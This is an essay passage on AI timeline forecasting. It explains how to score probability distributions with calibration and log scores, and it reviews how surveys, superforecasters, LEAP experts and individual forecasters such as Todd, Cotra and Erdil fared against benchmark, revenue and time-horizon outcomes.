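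Forecasters also disagree about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress without a compute shortage, which counts against the strongest claims that experiments limit progress, but a shortage could still begin to matter at three or five times the old pace. In a revised version six days later, Davidson added that even the first conclusion depends on taking METR's report at face value. The difference in evidence is a reason to give AI that beats experts at everything a lower probability and a longer tail, as the AI Futures Project does.

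Mowshowitz also argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case 2027 passes without AGI, which suits a curve with half its probability in one year. If 2027 does pass without AGI, the forecaster who gave it 50% should expect a large correction. Removing that 50% would double every later probability, so the 6% after 2070 would become 12%, more than the 10% they started with in August. The August curve would also have given exactly 12% at that point, so METR's report would no longer affect the figure.

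## Checking timeline distributions against what has happened

A timeline can follow every rule of probability and still be badly wrong. AGI's arrival will be a poor test, partly because it may be decades away and partly because a broad curve is consistent with almost any date. The invented forecaster's 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2051, and Toby Ord's covers about a century. An arrival in 2035 would be consistent with both.

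The people who forecast AGI also forecast things that happen sooner, such as test scores, time horizons and AI companies' revenue. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting AGI by a specific date, but wished the company had also made intermediate predictions that people could check before then.

### Scoring a whole curve

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. About 30% of the events they give a 30% chance should happen, and about 80% of outcomes should fall inside their 80% intervals. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because someone whose 80% intervals contain only half of all outcomes still has an even chance of AGI arriving within their interval.

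People can also be calibrated but uninformative if their intervals are very wide. The log score, used earlier to compare families of curves, rewards both calibration and precision. In bits, a forecast that gave 50% to what happened scores −1 and one that gave 25% scores −2, so scores closer to zero are better. The table compares two lognormal curves that start in January 2027 and have a median wait of 5 years. The narrow curve's 80% interval runs from 2.6 to 9.5 years, and the broad curve's runs from 1.1 to 23 years.

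| AGI arrives in | Narrow curve | Score | Broad curve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.3% | −4.9 | 13.3% | −2.9 |
| 2031 | 17.2% | −2.5 | 7.4% | −3.8 |
| 2046 | 0.1% | −9.9 | 0.9% | −6.8 |

The narrow curve scores slightly better than the broad one if AGI arrives near the median, and worse by a larger margin if it arrives very early or very late. But even arrival in 2028 would favour the broad curve by just 4 to 1, and arrival in 2031 would favour the narrow one by about 2 to 1. Years without AGI are even weaker evidence. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, that will favour a forecaster who gave it 5% over him by only about 1.6 to 1, or 0.7 bits.

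The log score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A person who believes something is 70% likely can expect to score −0.88 on average by saying so, but −1.10 by exaggerating to 90%.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

The largest check that published people's ranges used an AI Digest survey, which asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, who were not a representative sample of experts. Most were recruited through X and the AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

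| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
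| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is almost exactly what good calibration requires. Adding the other two questions lowers the figure to 77%. These percentages are based on 906 intervals but only seven outcomes, so a single surprising outcome can make a hundred people wrong at once. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

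The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey gave an outdated starting value, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise each of its own ratings of four dangers from its models. OpenAI dropped one of the ratings and raised the other three. The median forecasts for those three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give an average log score of −1.03. Answering 50% each time would have scored −1.

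People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but neither group's forecasts were clearly better. On a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.01 and the late group 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). These results, which cover one year of benchmarks, are therefore no reason to trust one group's AGI dates over the other's.

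### Forecasts that were too slow

In longer records, people have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI's results in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts' log scores were better by about 1.5 bits per question. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025, and it reached that level that month.

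Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended existing trends.

Todd graded forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026, including ones he had made as a member of LEAP, the institute's expert panel.

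| Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath | 94% by September |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon of 6 hours at 80% success, with a range of about 5 to 9 | On track |
| $225 billion in yearly revenue at the leading AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July |

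Superforecasters had expected those two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd suspects his own revenue forecast was too high, though the result may still fall within his range. He counts three of his five forecasts as inside their ranges, including one on the share of work tasks done with AI, and the other two as far too slow. If these were 80% ranges, three or fewer of the five would fall inside them about a quarter of the time by chance. Todd graded the forecasts himself, and some of the questions are still open. He did worse on unsolved mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

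Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on a logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He suggests adjusting company leaders' forecasts as well, since whatever they say will happen in six months will probably take six to eighteen.

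LEAP's other members made similar errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One commenter pointed out that the score meant solving 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved 3, so the jump in ability was smaller than it looked.

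In the same spring 2026 survey that gave LEAP's AGI dates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

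The experts' median forecast implied that time horizons would double about every seven months, matching the older trend. Doubling every four months would have led to a time horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast.

### When the ruler moves

Forecasters can also react too strongly to a surprise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year at 50% success. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By March, she considered this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She now guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

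In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is close to Cotra's January median and far below her revised guess. But METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so the 27 hours may not be comparable with results on the old ones. The February measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, while the top of Cotra's January range is less than 3 times the bottom. Because the measurement is less certain than her January forecast, we can't say with confidence whether that forecast was right.

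### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

If outcomes fall outside a forecaster's ranges too often, and on both sides, the ranges are too narrow and can be widened. If the misses are all on one side, moving the ranges is better, because widening them would also add probability on the other side, where no outcomes have fallen.

Epoch AI's survey gives little reason to widen the benchmark ranges, which contained about as many outcomes as they should have. For revenue, however, the outcome was almost twice the median forecast and fell outside 42% of the ranges, so most people needed a higher central estimate and many also needed a wider range. In both of his clear misses, Todd expected slower progress than occurred, which suggests a problem with his central estimates. LEAP's time-horizon medians suggest the same problem, but a result near or above the median doesn't show that anyone's range was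 too narrow.

Several misses in the same direction may reflect a single mistake. If all of a forecaster's questions depend on the overall pace of AI, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 10% chance of seeing every result land above the 90th percentile. Forecasters have also erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found AI 2027's predictions too fast overall, though by less when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. But AI 2027 underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project also underestimated the speed-up that surprised it in November.

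### Whether benchmarks track AGI

Faster progress on benchmarks than expected is a reason to expect AGI sooner only if AGI depends on the same progress. Suppose AI has advanced 1.5 times as fast on benchmarks as someone with a 10-year median expected. Their median should fall to 6.7 years if AGI depends on that progress, but stay at 10 if it depends on something the benchmarks don't measure. Someone who finds both equally plausible would have a median of about 8 years.

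Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has long expected AGI much later. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and that nobody knows how impressive AI must become before it can do so. Erdil instead extrapolated the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, and estimated that the world's remote-capable jobs pay about $20 trillion a year. At a constant growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, and gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance within ten.

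Revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected, and Erdil should give that more weight than a benchmark score. But the date still depends on how quickly growth slows. If AI companies' revenue grew from $100 billion in July 2026 at the 2025 rate, it would reach $20 trillion around the end of 2029. If the growth rate fell by 30% with each doubling, as in Erdil's forecast for Nvidia, revenue wouldn't reach that level until the early 2040s. Economic results also don't always beat forecasts. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmarks but slightly overestimated economic indicators.

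Lifland's side has relied more on benchmarks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that they didn't know what time horizon, if any finite one, would mean that AI could fully automate coding. METR was cautious from the start, opening its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by conceding that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear.

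Recent evidence supports some of Erdil's doubts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. None met the standard expected of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

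Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, and the gap stays the same, time horizons on real work would trail those on benchmarks by only about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the delay will grow too, and it will matter most for the late part of a timeline.

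Benchmarks can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same size. Without such a scale, progress that is 1.5 times as fast on benchmarks may not be 1.5 times as fast towards AGI.

Erdil's median has nevertheless moved more than twenty years earlier. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, his median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. By April 2025 it was about 2045 for all remote work. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives it as 2040 for full automation. The milestones differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the change.

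In that November interview, Erdil and Kokotajlo also made forecasts that people can check fairly soon. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. On a logarithmic score, Kokotajlo will beat Erdil by at least 1.3 bits if this happens, and Erdil will win by at least 0.7 bits if it doesn't.
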